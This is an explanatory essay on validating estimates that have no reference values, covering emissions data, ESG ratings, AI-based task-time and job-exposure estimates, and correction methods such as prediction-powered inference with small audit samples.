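Suppose a plume 2 kilometres long contains 400 kilograms of extra methane, and a weather model puts the wind at 7.2 kilometres an hour. The estimated emission rate is 400 × 7.2 / 2 = 1,440 kilograms an hour. If the wind was blowing at 10.8 kilometres an hour, the true rate was 2,160. Several teams using the same weather model would agree on roughly 1,440, and only the flow meter would show that their estimates were all a third too low.

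The result applies only to similar conditions. A dry, bright desert makes leaks easier to detect, and the teams knew where to look. The test provides little evidence about leaks in wet or snowy places, or about a site's annual emissions, since a satellite records only the moment it passes over. Still, nobody has a comparable meter for a company's entire supply chain.

### Checks that need no answer

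Some errors are detectable without a reference value because the estimate contradicts itself or a law of physics. The table gives a made-up example of an estimate that fails each kind of check.

| Check | An estimate that fails |
|---|---|
| Mass balance | A 1.2 kg kettle contains 1.6 kg of parts |
| Minimum energy | A factory melts aluminium with 0.1 kWh per kg, although melting it from room temperature takes about 0.3 |
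| Parts and whole | A company's total is 100 tonnes, but its divisions add up to 130 |
| Units | A footprint per tonne of paper appears as the footprint of one pack |
| Stability | "PP pellets" and "polypropylene pellets" get different emission factors, although PP is an abbreviation of polypropylene |
| Response to a real change | Twice as much of the same steel gives the same emissions |

An estimate that fails one of these checks must contain a mistake, even if its total is correct. This makes the conservation of mass result the most secure finding in *PCFBench*. It doesn't depend on the experts' emission factors or on any published footprint.

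The stability check is more useful when repeated many times. Ulissi and colleagues ran Watershed's matching tool ten times on each material and calculated the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The share was 100% for materials whose names exactly matched a database entry, 91% for other materials with a good match, and 83% for those with a poor match. Human reviewers can therefore start with the materials whose answers vary most.

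Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. If the model corrected the weight of steel in the kettle but kept the factor of 8 for electronics, the kettle would pass every check in the table and its total would still be 24% too low. A spend-based estimate that always gives 100 tonnes for steel that caused 180 would also pass. A calculation can even leave out a whole stage, such as the use of the product, and still be consistent. Asking models to judge pairs of contradictory claims has a similar limit, because it proves only a minimum amount of shared error.

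A check also becomes less informative when a developer builds it into the estimator. Watershed's tool uses ordinary code to enforce mass balance as it constructs a footprint, which is sensible because it removes some mistakes. But a model that has to make the weights add up may change a correct weight instead of the wrong one. It could keep the mistaken 0.9 kilograms of steel in the kettle and cut the plastic from 0.5 kilograms to 0.1. The parts would then add up to the correct 1.2 kilograms, but two weights would be wrong instead of one.

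Developers can test the people or programs that check estimates by planting errors on purpose. Watershed put four into a sample of 20 AI-generated footprints, and an outside expert who didn't know about them found all four. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors would still find all four about 6% of the time. Developers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. If the developer and the reviewer both trust the same faulty emission factor, the developer won't plant that error and the reviewer won't look for it.

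## Tests against later measurements

Researchers can back-test some estimates against figures that arrive later or that they withheld from the estimator. Such tests are rare for emissions. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) reviewed 20 global emissions datasets and found that 15 relied mainly on comparisons with other datasets to show their accuracy.

The quickest kind of back-test withholds cases whose values are already known. For example, a developer might train a model on 800 of 1,000 companies that publish their emissions, then compare its predictions for the other 200 with the published figures. Because all 1,000 companies publish, this test doesn't measure the model's accuracy on companies that don't, which are the ones customers need estimates for.

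A researcher can record a forecast and wait for the measurement. Nobody can adjust the forecast to fit the answer, and a language model can't have memorised a figure that doesn't exist yet. However, the answer may take years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. The forecast may also come true for reasons unrelated to the estimate.

Data vendors can also search their archives for estimates they sold before a company published its own figures, and compare the two. These companies are more like the ones customers care about, but companies that start publishing may differ from those that never do. The vendor also has to use the estimates it originally sold, because a newer model used to recalculate them may have been trained on the published figures.

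### Predicting Scope 3 figures for withheld companies

Nguyen, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues compared three data vendors' Scope 3 figures and also tested whether machine learning could predict such figures from a company's industry and accounts. They divided the companies into five groups, trained each model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, keeping all of a company's years in the same group. Otherwise a model could have predicted a car maker's 2017 emissions from its 2016 and 2018 figures, which wouldn't be possible for a company that has never published its emissions.

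The simplest method multiplied a company's revenue by its industry's median emissions per dollar. The table compares it with a regression that selects the most useful financial variables, and with a linear forest, which combines a regression with decision trees. The numbers are average errors on a natural logarithmic scale, so lower is better.

| Method | Predicting the total directly | Predicting each category and adding up |
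|---|---|---|
| Industry median | 1.88 | 1.35 |
| Regression | 1.85 | 1.31 |
| Linear forest | 1.77 | 1.32 |

Machine learning reduced the error by 6% when the models predicted the total directly (from 1.88 to 1.77). Predicting each category separately reduced the linear forest's error by 25% (from 1.77 to 1.32). The published abstract credits both gains to machine learning, but the same change reduced the industry median's error by 28%. Some of the second gain may also come from an easier test, because only about 8,800 of the 11,100 annual records had a breakdown by category.

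Even the best models were far off. An average error of 1.31 means a typical prediction was too high or too low by a factor of about 3.7. The regression's median error was 72%, and only 30% of its predictions were within 50% of the published figure. Business travel was the easiest category to predict, with a median error of 60%. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that estimates for companies that don't report have high absolute errors even with machine learning. Three of them worked for a carbon data company that had a commercial agreement with their university, so they had, if anything, an incentive to report smaller errors.

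A model can score much higher when the withheld values come from a formula. *Bridging the SME reporting gap* reports an R² of 0.89 for small firms' Scope 1 emissions and 0.72 for Scope 2. But the researchers had estimated those emissions from the firms' financial transactions, so the scores measure how well one estimate reproduces another.

### Companies that stay silent

Testing on randomly withheld companies can't show whether companies that don't publish their emissions pollute more than similar ones that do. In this invented example, 200 companies have the same size and industry. 120 of them emit 100 tonnes each, and half of those publish. The other 80 emit 300 tonnes each, and a quarter of those publish.

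| | Companies emitting 100 tonnes | Companies emitting 300 tonnes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 60 | 20 | 150 tonnes |
| Stay silent | 60 | 60 | 200 tonnes |

A model trained on the companies that publish will predict about 150 tonnes for every company of this kind. In a test on publishing companies withheld from its training, its predictions will be right on average. But its estimates for companies that don't publish will be a quarter too low, and testing it on more publishing companies won't reveal this.

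Crippa, Berg and Rigobon (2026), in *Corporate Omissions*, tried to correct for this among roughly 8,300 American public companies a year, of which 4% disclosed Scope 1 emissions in 2012 and 17% in 2023. Their method gives more weight to companies that resemble the silent ones:

weight of a publishing company = probability of staying silent at its emissions level / probability of publishing

In the example, the weight is 1 for companies that emit 100 tonnes and 3 for those that emit 300. The weighted average is (60 × 1 × 100 + 20 × 3 × 300) / (60 + 60) = 200 tonnes, which is correct. With real companies, this kind of correction raised estimates of average Scope 1 emissions by 15% to 19% compared with the usual methods.

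Nobody knows how likely companies at each emissions level are to stay silent, because nobody knows what the silent companies emit. The researchers inferred this probability by assuming that, after accounting for size, sector and reporting rules, time and the state of the economy affect emissions but not the decision to publish. This assumption is questionable, since the share of companies that publish quadrupled over the period. When the researchers checked their estimates against companies that later began to publish, the correction reduced the underestimates for the largest emitters. This supports the direction of the correction, but is weaker evidence about companies that are still silent.

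Researchers also use estimates for companies that don't report their emissions. *Greenhouse gases emissions* (2022) notes that an influential study of 14,468 companies relied on Trucost's data without mentioning that most of the figures were estimates.

### Old estimates and later disclosures

The ratings company MSCI has compared its archive with later disclosures. *Filling the Blanks* (Shakdwipee and Lee, 2016) identified 277 companies that first published their 2013 Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2015. It compared these figures with estimates from MSCI's model, which relies on what similar companies disclose, and from an input-output model.

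| | MSCI's model | Input-output model |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | +7% | +208% |
| Between 33% below and 50% above the disclosed figure | about 60% | 17% |
| More than 50% too high | 23% | 75% |
| More than 33% too low | about 17% | about 8% |

MSCI's model was clearly better by this test. The median error of 7% means that overestimates and underestimates nearly balanced, not that a typical estimate was off by 7%. For example, five estimates with errors of −60%, −30%, +7%, +50% and +120% also have a median error of +7%. About two in five of MSCI's estimates fell outside a fairly generous range.

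MSCI sells its estimates and also checked the disclosures used as reference values. Its checks can be sensible. For example, when an Asian utility left its power stations' emissions out of its published figure, an analyst replaced that figure with MSCI's own estimate, which was more than 150 times higher. But a vendor that rejects disclosures because they look wrong will tend to keep the ones that match its expectations, which makes its estimates look more accurate.

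An estimator can also be too high for roughly as many companies as it is too low and still get the total badly wrong. *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system* (2025) used purchases of oil and gas to estimate the emissions of 106 companies in the EU's emissions trading system. These companies must pay for their emissions and have them independently verified, so the reported figures are better reference values than most. The estimates were too low for 60 companies and too high for 46, but they added up to 6 million tonnes, compared with 16 million reported. The method presumably missed large amounts of coal and the carbon dioxide that some processes, such as cement making, release from raw materials.

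For an investor who wants to avoid the worst polluters, identifying them matters more than keeping the average error low. Vitali Kalesnik, summarising research on corporate emissions data from 2010 to 2016, writes that vendors' estimates were 2.4 times less effective than reported figures at identifying the worst polluters.

### Disclosures that change later

The result of a back-test also depends on when someone runs it. *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations* found that companies later revised 59% of the emissions they had reported. They had more often reported too little than too much, and the understated emissions came to more than twice the overstated ones. The companies were in the S&P 500 (Harvey, 2025, *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*). Data vendors don't appear to pick up these revisions.

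Suppose a vendor estimates 1,150 tonnes for a company that then publishes 1,000. The estimate looks 15% too high. Two years later the company revises its figure to 1,200, which makes the same estimate 4% too low. If the vendor had lowered its estimates after the first comparison, it would have made them less accurate.

Some of the errors in companies' emissions reports may be deliberate. In *Emissions restatements after the SEC's request for public input on climate-related disclosures*, Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues (2025) concluded that the revisions they studied were consistent with both weak reporting systems and motives to underreport. In *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) examined 480 climate controversies and found that companies underreported for four years afterwards. However, they detected this by comparing the reports with a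 model's estimates, which are the kind of figure a back-test is supposed to check.

Emissions figures that an outside firm has checked are probably better reference values than unchecked ones. Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, found that companies with checked figures reported 9.5% more carbon relative to their size than their peers did, although companies that pay for verification may differ in other ways.

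### What the new disclosure rules will supply

Disclosure laws should produce figures from companies that wouldn't have volunteered them. The EU's main law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, will cover fewer companies than planned, because in early 2026 the EU limited it to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The EU had already delayed key obligations in April 2025, as Crippa and colleagues note. Most of the covered companies that don't report yet are due to start in 2028, with figures for 2027. California's SB 253, passed in 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027.

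If vendors deposit their estimates with an independent party before the first reports appear, the comparison will show how well they estimated companies that had not yet reported. But these rules will not cover smaller companies, the ones for which customers will still need estimates.

The new Scope 3 figures will mostly be estimates themselves, because companies calculate them from emission factors. King's College London's *how companies could be gaming their reported greenhouse gas emissions* describes a study in which switching from a British government dataset of emission factors to an American one would have raised companies' reported emissions by 5.4% on average. The change was largest for Scope 3, especially where companies calculated emissions from spending. Many reports will probably also be incomplete, since only 13% of the companies in a broad global index had reported their two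 most important Scope 3 categories by May 2025, according to MSCI's *Material, But Missing*.

A back-test against such figures mainly shows whether a vendor can predict a company's accounting. In the steel example, a vendor's estimate of 102 tonnes would look very accurate if the manufacturer reported the spend-based figure of 100. If the manufacturer then got the mill's fuel records and reported 178 for the same steel, the same estimate would look 43% too low.

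### ESG ratings and later news

ESG quality has no true value that a later measurement could reveal, but researchers can test whether ratings predict events that a good rating should predict. Serafeim and Yoon (2023), in *Stock price reactions to ESG news*, used news about companies' environmental and social conduct, such as a new eco-friendly initiative or a factory accident that injures workers (Kellogg Insight, 2021). They averaged the ratings of MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters for thousands of companies and compared the average with daily news up to 2018, according to Mirova's *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*. Software scored each story as positive or negative.

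Companies with higher average ratings later had more positive news, with a steady increase from the lowest-rated fifth of companies to the highest. The ratings predicted this news less well when the agencies strongly disagreed about a company.

This is some evidence that agreement between agencies is informative. Suppose three agencies rate one company 70, 70 and 70, and another 40, 70 and 100. Both average 70, but if the agencies' errors are at least partly independent, the second average is more likely to be far from the truth. But the result doesn't rule out shared errors. If the agencies all give credit for long reports, a company with a large publicity department may get high ratings and also place more flattering stories in the press, even if it treats its workers no better than its competitors do.

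Later news also partly continues earlier news. An agency that lowers a company's rating after a scandal may predict the next month's bad news because newspapers are still covering the scandal. A stricter test is whether the rating improves a forecast based on what people already know. *Are ESG ratings informative to forecast market risk?* (Boucher, Le Lann and colleagues, 2023) develops a formal test of this kind for a company's *idiosyncratic risk*, the part of its share price movements that the wider market doesn't explain.

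Serafeim and Yoon also found that when the agencies disagreed, the ratings of the agency that had best predicted the news also predicted share returns. This suggests that averaging the ratings can discard information that one agency has. But the researchers chose not to predict in advance which agency would do best, because the agencies don't fully disclose their methods. Ruling out luck would require testing the same agency on later years.

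### How long a task would have taken

Anthropic asked Claude to read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI had cut this time by 80%. These tasks have no recorded times without AI, but many older tasks do, so Anthropic used those records to check how well Claude estimates task times.

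Anthropic's check used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects, with records of the developers' own time estimates and the time they actually spent. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and had done similar tasks before. The table also includes a later check by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, but METR had no recorded times to use.

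| Estimator | Compared with | Correlation of logarithms | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Recorded times | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recorded times | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | Recorded times | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| METR's AI judge | 34 human estimates | 0.83 | not given |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for how well they rank tasks by time, but the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in recorded times, compared with about 21% for Claude's.

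Anthropic also tested whether Claude gave similar answers when the researchers reworded the question. The correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93, but the correlation with recorded times was about half as high, so this consistency was a poor guide to accuracy.

Claude overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high more often than too low. Overestimating the time a task takes without AI inflates the estimated saving. If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 20 with it, AI saves 67% of the time, but if Claude estimates 100 minutes without AI, the saving appears to be 80%. Many of the tasks in the conversations are short, so such errors could be common. The check tested only the estimates of time without AI, and only for software work, though people also asked Claude for help with things like legal documents and menus. Randomised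 trials, which time people doing the same kind of work with and without AI, have mostly found smaller savings, from 56% down to 14%, and in one application AI made people slower.

METR studied 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a programming tool, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Nobody had done these tasks without AI, so METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 made by its own staff, 26 of them by people reviewing their own transcripts. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and mostly higher.

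The correlation of 0.83 is much higher than Claude's 0.46, but it measures agreement between two estimators. Suppose METR's staff were as good as the developers in Anthropic's data, whose estimates correlated with recorded times at 0.67. If the staff's estimates correlate with the true times at *a*, and the judge's with the staff's at *b*, the judge's own correlation with the true times must lie between these limits:

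*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) = 0.56 ± 0.41

So it could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.97. The judge and the staff might have misjudged the same tasks, perhaps because long, tidy programs look like more work than they were.

METR treats its result, that AI made the seven people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks, as a loose upper limit. One reason is that people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise do. In the eight pieces of work that one staff member assessed, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Nobody could record how long that work would have taken without AI, because nobody would have done it.

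METR tried making estimates from transcripts because trials in which people give up AI have become expensive. Those trials provide the recorded times needed to check the estimates, and they get more expensive as AI improves.

### Job exposure and what happened next

Language models give fairly similar estimates of which jobs AI could affect, especially when the comparison includes physical jobs. One way to test these estimates is to compare them with the tasks people actually use AI for. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) compares exposure scores with a measure that Anthropic researchers built from people's use of Claude. When the scoring models could consult news articles, research abstracts and facts about each workplace, the correlation with observed use rose by 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model. Scores produced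 without this evidence were often far above observed use.

However, the measure of observed use isn't independent of the scores. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, explain that Anthropic's researchers set a task's observed use to 0 if it accounted for fewer than 100 of the conversations. They also set it to 0 if the 2023 exposure index had scored the task below 0.5, as it had for about 44% of tasks. If the index wrongly gave 0 to a task that chefs bring to Claude every day, observed use would also be 0, and the wrong score would appear correct.

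The gap between exposure scores and observed use is also weak evidence that the scores are too high. Observed use averaged 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the measure covers one company's product at a time when many workplaces had barely started using AI. The scales also differ, since a task that AI could do in half the time scores 1 for exposure, while a task that people do with Claude's help but under their own control scores 0.5 for use. Mouchel and colleagues accept that observed use depends on adoption.

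Other researchers test the scores against job losses. American workers in exposed occupations, such as programming and office administration, fared worse after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, as the scores seem to have predicted. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) finds that the decline began before the launch, using monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk of unemployment than workers in jobs such as construction. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022, and the risk in exposed jobs levelled off after the launch.

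The change followed interest rates, which the US central bank began to raise about eight months before ChatGPT's launch. When the researchers left interest rates out of their regression, exposure to AI appeared to have a large and statistically significant effect after the launch. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, that effect was no longer significant, and including it barely improved the model's fit. Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. This gap also opened before the launch.

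The exposure scores could therefore have passed a back-test for the wrong reason. They pick out office jobs, which may have suffered from something other than AI that affected them all at once. Remote work is another possible cause. Steele and Cruz cite a study of job advertisements in four countries that found a correlation of 0.7 between the jobs people can do from home and the jobs AI can help with.

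Frank and colleagues haven't shown that AI had no effect. Interest rates and the use of AI both rose during much of the period, so a regression can't cleanly separate their effects. The evidence on timing is harder to dismiss, but unemployment risk in computing jobs rose after the launch in a few states, including California and Washington, and the data end before the more capable models of 2026. The lead author is also affiliated with an institute at Microsoft, which sells AI products.

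The forecast could also have failed even if the scores were right. A high score means AI could speed up a job's tasks, and Steele and Cruz point out that this doesn't have to eliminate any jobs. If AI halves the time it takes to write a market report, and clients respond by ordering three times as many, the company needs 50% more analysts.

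## Correcting estimates with a small measured sample

Researchers don't have to wait for companies to publish figures. They can choose a few cases, measure the quantity there, and use the errors they find to correct the average of all the estimates. The cases they measure are an *audit sample*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this with estimates from any machine-learning model. For an average, the formula is:

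corrected average = average of all estimates + average of (measured value − estimate) in the audit sample

Suppose an AI system estimates the emissions of 10,000 firms, and the estimates average 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 180. Auditors choose 100 of the firms at random and measure what they emit. The estimates for these 100 firms average 90 tonnes and the measurements average 120, so the estimates are 30 tonnes too low on average. Adding 30 to the average estimate for all the firms gives a corrected average of 130 tonnes.

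This figure is uncertain because the auditors saw the errors for only 100 firms. If those errors have a standard deviation of 80, then:

standard error = √(80²/100 + 180²/10,000) = √(64 + 3.24) ≈ 8.2

The second term matters only if the 10,000 firms are a sample from a larger population, and it is small here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table compares the result with two simpler methods, assuming that true emissions have a standard deviation of 200 tonnes.

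| Method | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 100 | 1.8 | 96 to 104 |
| Audit sample alone | 120 | 20 | 81 to 159 |
| Estimates corrected by the audit | 130 | 8.2 | 114 to 146 |

Using the estimates alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval ignores their errors. The audit alone is sound but imprecise, and auditors would have to measure almost 600 firms to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one. The estimates help because they account for most of the differences between firms, so the auditors only need to learn the estimates' average error.

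This method also removes errors that several models share, which averaging the models can't do. If a faulty emission factor lowered every model's estimate for each firm by another 50 tonnes, the estimates would average 50, the auditors would find a shortfall of 80, and the corrected average would still be 130. Averaging models still helps if it makes the errors vary less from firm to firm. Cutting their standard deviation from 80 to 60 would reduce the standard error to about 6.

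Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets in which they knew all the true values and could hide most of them. In one test, they estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite-based predictions and labels that came largely from field visits. They needed 21 labelled parcels to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the predictions. Across six such comparisons, the method needed 15% to 60% fewer labels. Treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the right answer every time.

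Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses to estimate an average is the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976. The work on PPI extends the method to other kinds of analysis and provides software.

### Poor estimates and small samples

Bad estimates can make the result worse than the audit alone. If the errors in the example had a standard deviation of 250, the standard error would be about 25 instead of 20. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by adding a weight:

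corrected average = audit average + weight × (average of all estimates − average of estimates in the audit sample)

In the example, this is 120 + weight × (100 − 90). A weight of 1 gives 130, as before, and a weight of 0 ignores the estimates. The method calculates the weight from the data, and with a large audit sample the result is essentially never worse than using the audit alone.

With a small sample, the choice of weight is unreliable. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that for normally distributed data the estimates help only if their correlation with the true values exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of measured cases. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 cases and 0.35 for 10. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for evaluating AI models, sets a minimum of 15 labelled cases.

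This is harder for emissions because a few firms emit most of the total, and a random sample of 100 could easily miss them, which would make the interval too narrow. Auditors can measure a larger share of the big firms, as long as they weight the results by each group's share of all firms. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 firms are large, and the auditors measure 50 large and 50 small firms, finding average shortfalls of 210 and 10 tonnes. The simple average is 110 tonnes, but only a tenth of the firms are large, so the right correction is 0.1 × 210 + 0.9 × 10 = 30 tonnes per firm. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate intervals for samples like this.

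*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas that auditors can use to work out in advance how many cases to measure. In the original example, getting the average to within 10 tonnes would take about 280 measured firms with the AI estimates and about 1,540 without them.

### Correcting research that uses language models

The same approach can correct estimates of relationships between variables. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, had language models sort US congressional bills into policy areas such as health and defence, then related each bill's area to facts such as its sponsor's party. Trained people had already labelled the same bills.

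A model can be accurate on most bills and still distort such a comparison if it makes more mistakes for one party than the other. Suppose a model labels 20% of Democrats' bills and 14% of Republicans' bills as health bills, a gap of 6 points. In a sample that people have also labelled, the model's share is 5 points too high for Democrats and 1 point too high for Republicans. The model's errors account for 4 points of the gap, so the corrected gap is 2 points.

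Ludwig and colleagues tested this correction by repeatedly drawing 5,000 bills at random and using the human labels for only 250 of them. They did this for many combinations of policy area, bill characteristic, model and prompt. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the estimate calculated from the human labels for all 10,000 bills in the study. The "poor case" is the rate that only one combination in twenty fell below.

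| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, poor case | Corrected, median | Corrected, poor case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The corrected results were also more accurate on average than those from the 250 human labels alone, and 125 labels worked about as well. Estimates from the newer models still needed correction, although both models were small versions.

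The correction also helps when regression results change with the choice of model, because every model's corrected result estimates the same quantity. A researcher could still try several models and publish the most convenient result, but the corrected results should differ much less.

### Conditions for a valid correction

The auditors must choose the cases at random, or know how the chance of selection varied and weight for it. Published emissions don't qualify, because companies decide whether to disclose them. A random audit can fail in the same way if the dirtiest firms refuse to take part. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem using house prices in 46,418 locations, making expensive locations more likely to be measured. Every method gave biased results, including using the measured sample alone. Weighting can correct for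 a sample with too many large firms, because the auditors know each firm's size, but not for selection that depends on the unknown emissions themselves.

The model also must not have learned from the audited cases, because it will make smaller errors on them than on the rest. When Song and colleagues broke this rule, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time for three of the four quantities they estimated. Researchers who have to train a model on the audit sample can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which divides the sample into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. With a language model, the safest audit uses new measurements, since the model may remember published ones.

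The method corrects the average, but individual estimates can still be far off. Adding 30 tonnes to every firm's estimate would fix the average, but the errors for individual firms would still have a standard deviation of 80 tonnes. A firm with a corrected figure of 180 could easily emit 100 or 260. The correction can also be wrong for a group of firms. If 20 of the 100 audited firms make steel and their estimates are 150 tonnes too low on average, while the other 80 have no average error, the overall shortfall is still 30 tonnes. Adding 30 to every estimate would leave the steel makers' estimates 120 tonnes too low on average and the others 30 tonnes too high.

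Finally, the measurements must not be systematically too high or too low. The corrected average tends towards whatever the auditors' method would give if they applied it to every firm. If their figures were all 25% too low, the measurements in the example would average 90 tonnes instead of 120, the same as the estimates for those firms. The auditors would find no shortfall, so the corrected average would be 100 instead of 130, and the interval wouldn't reflect the error. Random measurement errors only widen the interval. An audit of Scope 3 estimates would therefore need suppliers' fuel and electricity records for a random sample of purchases, since suppliers' published totals may rely on the same emission factors as the estimates. An audit of city traffic estimates would need vehicle counts on randomly chosen streets, because existing counts are mainly from big roads.

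### When no case can be measured

Ludwig and colleagues suggest first asking whether any procedure exists, even in principle, that the researcher would trust. If one exists but is expensive, they recommend using it on a small sample.

When labels are too expensive to check, Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose combining at least three models. Their method assumes that the models' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and for features of the text, such as its difficulty. This is more realistic than Dawid and Skene's assumption because it allows all the models to make more errors on the same difficult texts. But if all the models have learned the same false fact about a company, features of the text may not account for their shared error.

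ESG quality has no trusted measurement procedure until someone defines it. Ludwig and colleagues warn against defining a concept as whatever a particular model produces, because the concept would then change with every new model. A narrower definition, such as injuries per million hours worked, including contractors, could make measurement possible. Even for a broad rating, auditors could check 100 random facts in an agency's database against public records to estimate how often the facts are wrong, though this would not show whether the rating weights them correctly.

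*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) first defines the footprint of using an AI model, then reports a range for training's share of it. The definition includes running and training the model, idle capacity, data centre overheads and hardware manufacture. Training's share is between 32% and 56%, depending on how much text the model will process over its lifetime, which developers of the leading models don't disclose. If nothing else changes, that range corresponds to a 2.7-fold difference in the assumed amount of text.

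Researchers can also report a range over several defensible measures. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) related the employment of American workers between 2015 and 2024 to six measures of jobs' exposure to AI. The estimated effects differed by a factor of eleven, and the effect from a measure based on patent texts had the opposite sign to those from measures based on language models. Using a statistical rule chosen in advance, they concluded that the patent measure captured something different and left it out. The other five gave a combined effect of −0.239, give or take 1.23%.

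That narrow range covers only the uncertainty that arises because the measures stretch or compress the exposure scale differently. It leaves out sampling error and assumes that the measures' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when four of the five come from language models. Ogut and Yin don't interpret the result as showing that AI caused job losses. They suggest that the method could work for ESG ratings, but it would first need a similar check that the ratings measure the same thing, which is uncertain because the agencies' ratings differ in scope.

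A range of estimates from different methods can also miss the true value entirely. Duan and colleagues estimated a private-equity firm's Scope 1 and 2 emissions by multiplying its revenue by average emissions per dollar of revenue in its industry, using industry groups of different breadth. The estimates ranged from roughly 44,000 to 91,000 tonnes, 58 to 121 times the 750 tonnes the firm had reported. They all relied on the assumption that the firm's emissions per dollar were typical of its group.

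Anyone who uses a range should then check whether different values within it would lead to different decisions. The table adds a third firm to the earlier invented example, in which the ESG ranking of two firms depended on the weights.

| Firm | Environment | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 55 |

An investor who wants to exclude the worst firm can drop C, which scores lowest in every category and so comes last whatever the weights. The choice between A and B depends on the weights, so the investor still has to decide whether environmental or social matters count for more.

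When a decision depends on a quantity that someone could measure, the range of estimates shows what a measurement would be worth. In the steel example, the two emission factors gave emissions of 100 and 200 tonnes. At a carbon tariff of $80 a tonne, the difference is $8,000, so it could be worth paying the mill a few hundred dollars for its fuel records.
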